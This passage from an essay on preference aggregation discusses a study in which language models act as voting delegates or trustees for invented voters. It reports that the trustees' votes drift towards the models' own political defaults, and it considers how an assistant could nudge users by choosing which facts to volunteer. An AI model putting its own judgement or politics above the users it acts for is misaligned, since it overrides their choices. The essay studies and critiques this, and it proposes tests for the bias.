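$$\sum_j p_j\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}\Big)$$

So each person counts once for herself, plus once more for every person who cares about her as much as about themselves. A popular man might count twenty times as much as a lonely woman. If others dislike someone, $a_{ij}$ is negative and she counts as less than one person. For example, if Tess has no special feeling for Sam but resents Ruth, and dislikes each unit of Ruth's gain half as much as she would dislike losing a unit herself, then Tess's score falls to −4.5, the total is −1.5, and Ruth counts as half a person.

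Harsanyi wanted to leave out hostile preferences, such as malice and envy. That would protect Ruth from resentment but not from Tess's fondness for Sam. Dworkin went further and wanted to leave out all preferences about what other people should get, which he called external preferences.

But most of the values that explain the votes in this report are external preferences. Angel Strong's opposition to abortion and gay marriage concerns other people's lives, as does a rich liberal's support for Medicaid. A system that filtered out all such preferences would treat every voter as a pocketbook voter, and would treat Strong as if she cared only about her insurance.

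When adding up people's preferences, it helps to ask what the total will be used for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include the person's moral views. In their example, users are asked whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. If most say yes, the developer has still learned very little about whether the chatbot should be allowed to write them.

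Mixing the two kinds of answer can be worse than using either. Suppose that Ruth answers for the whole group and reports its total gain, +1, while Sam and Tess each answer for themselves and report −2. The sum is −3, which counts against keeping the insurance, and Ruth has lost most of her influence on the result by answering for the group. If all three had answered for the group, they would have agreed to keep the insurance. In a simple majority vote, they would end it by two to one if they voted on their own finances and keep it unanimously if they voted on the total.

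Sen's distinction shows why no simple filter will work. If Tess suffers when Sam does, her suffering is part of her welfare, and a sum of welfare that leaves it out is incomplete, even though including it favours people with friends. If she isn't upset but believes that taxing Sam is wrong, she loses nothing when he is taxed. Her belief may still be correct, and she can vote on it or try to persuade Ruth of it, but it isn't a benefit or a loss that anyone can add to Sam's.

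### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice for elected representatives. A representative can act as a delegate and vote as the constituents would, or act as a trustee and do what he or she thinks is best for them, as Edmund Burke promised the electors of Bristol in 1774.

Fulay and colleagues gave both roles to language models, in the study of 100 invented voters whose predicted votes drifted towards the models' own defaults. GPT-4o had written the voters' biographies. As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted whether that person would vote yes or no on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for the person in the short term and in the long term. The researchers then combined the scores:

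$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1 - \alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The trustee votes for whichever result has the higher $U$. (In another version, the model scored six five-year periods.)

One of the voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored her outcomes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if the policy passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. The weighted totals are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the trustee votes yes if it puts more weight on the long term than on the short term.

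The delegate and the trustee can also disagree when patience isn't the issue. Margaret is a Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. The delegate, this time GPT-4o, predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. The trustee scored the benefit to her at 85 and 90 if the pension passed and at 50 and 40 if it failed, so it votes yes at any value of $\alpha$. This trustee serves her interests rather than her informed preferences, because its instructions asked how much each result would benefit her. Her belief in self-reliance could therefore count only as far as acting on it made her better off, and a commitment in Sen's sense would not count at all.

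The table shows how often the votes matched the model's own default position on issues that divide experts, averaged over four models. The trustee figures use a heavy weight on the long term.

| Voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift towards the defaults as bias. I suspect that only some of it is. Poorer people would probably gain from universal healthcare and a free pension, so a trustee that looks only at their interests should favour both, whatever the model's politics. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet moved away from its default. It opposed an increase when asked for its own view but voted for one on behalf of 64 per cent of voters as a delegate and 72 per cent as a trustee. Bias better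 explains the results on eating less meat to help the environment, which three of the four trustees judged good for practically every voter.

The scores can also be unstable. GPT-4o mini, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, rated all the voters as better off with universal healthcare. When the researchers gave it the opposite proposal, that people should choose and pay for their own plans, it rated 42 per cent of the same voters as better off under that too.

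One clear advantage of trustees is that they can correct voters' mistakes, which a delegate would pass on. On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, most of the models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. Agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent for Republican voters and from 79 to 88 per cent for poorer voters.

The delegates seem to have had their own bias, which was to rely heavily on party. All four predicted that 63 to 65 per cent of voters would support universal healthcare, and 64 of the 100 voters were not Republicans. A program that used only the party label in each biography would have produced almost the same figure. Real Republicans are less predictable than that, as the votes to expand Medicaid in Idaho and South Dakota showed (though that is a much smaller step than universal healthcare), so a delegate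 that works this way represents the voter's party more than the voter.

### What should the assistant do with the ballot?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the assistant neither role, because both treat the user's choices or welfare as a quantity to match or maximise. They suggest that people first evaluate the options by each relevant value, then try to weigh those values against one another, and then choose. The weighing sometimes fails. A woman may know that one candidate is better for her faith and the other for her health, but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. A trustee that scores the candidates 70 and 50 has made up a rate for her.

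In their view, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't carry a preference over from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk the person out of hurting someone in anger, and might refuse to help them do it. The people affected should negotiate these standards.

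Those people can agree on how an assistant should handle a ballot even though they include voters who disagree about abortion or Medicaid and may also disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights can both want an assistant that never changes a vote without the user's knowledge, if only because neither side knows whose values the next model will have.

OpenAI took a similar position in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. According to the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company wants neither a model that follows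 instructions only literally nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to reconsider. It can mention those facts or suggest thinking again, as it might before someone sends an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already changed her mind.

In Gabriel's terms, the assistant uses informed preferences to choose what to tell the user, who still decides how it acts. It would tell the woman on Medicaid that the Republican candidate for state senate supports abortion rights, that the ballot measure protects her insurance, and that the candidate for governor plans to cut it. Then it would mark whatever she chose. She would probably change two of her three votes and keep the one for governor.

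An assistant marking her ballot has two reasons not to give weight to other people on Medicaid as well. First, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody. Second, the other people on Medicaid have their own ballots, so an assistant that used hers to serve their interests would count those interests twice. She may still decide to vote for their sake herself.

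OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several principles point to the same answer.

Deciding which facts to raise can be difficult. Suppose an assistant always warns conservatives on Medicaid about their insurance but never tells rich liberals that their votes might raise their taxes. Even if everything it said were true, it would be pushing both groups towards the same party. The Spec tells models to approach questions objectively unless the user asks for a particular perspective, and not to assume she wants one based on what they think she would like to hear. Developers could test for this bias by giving a model pairs of invented users with opposite politics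 and equally large sums at stake, and comparing the facts it volunteers to each.
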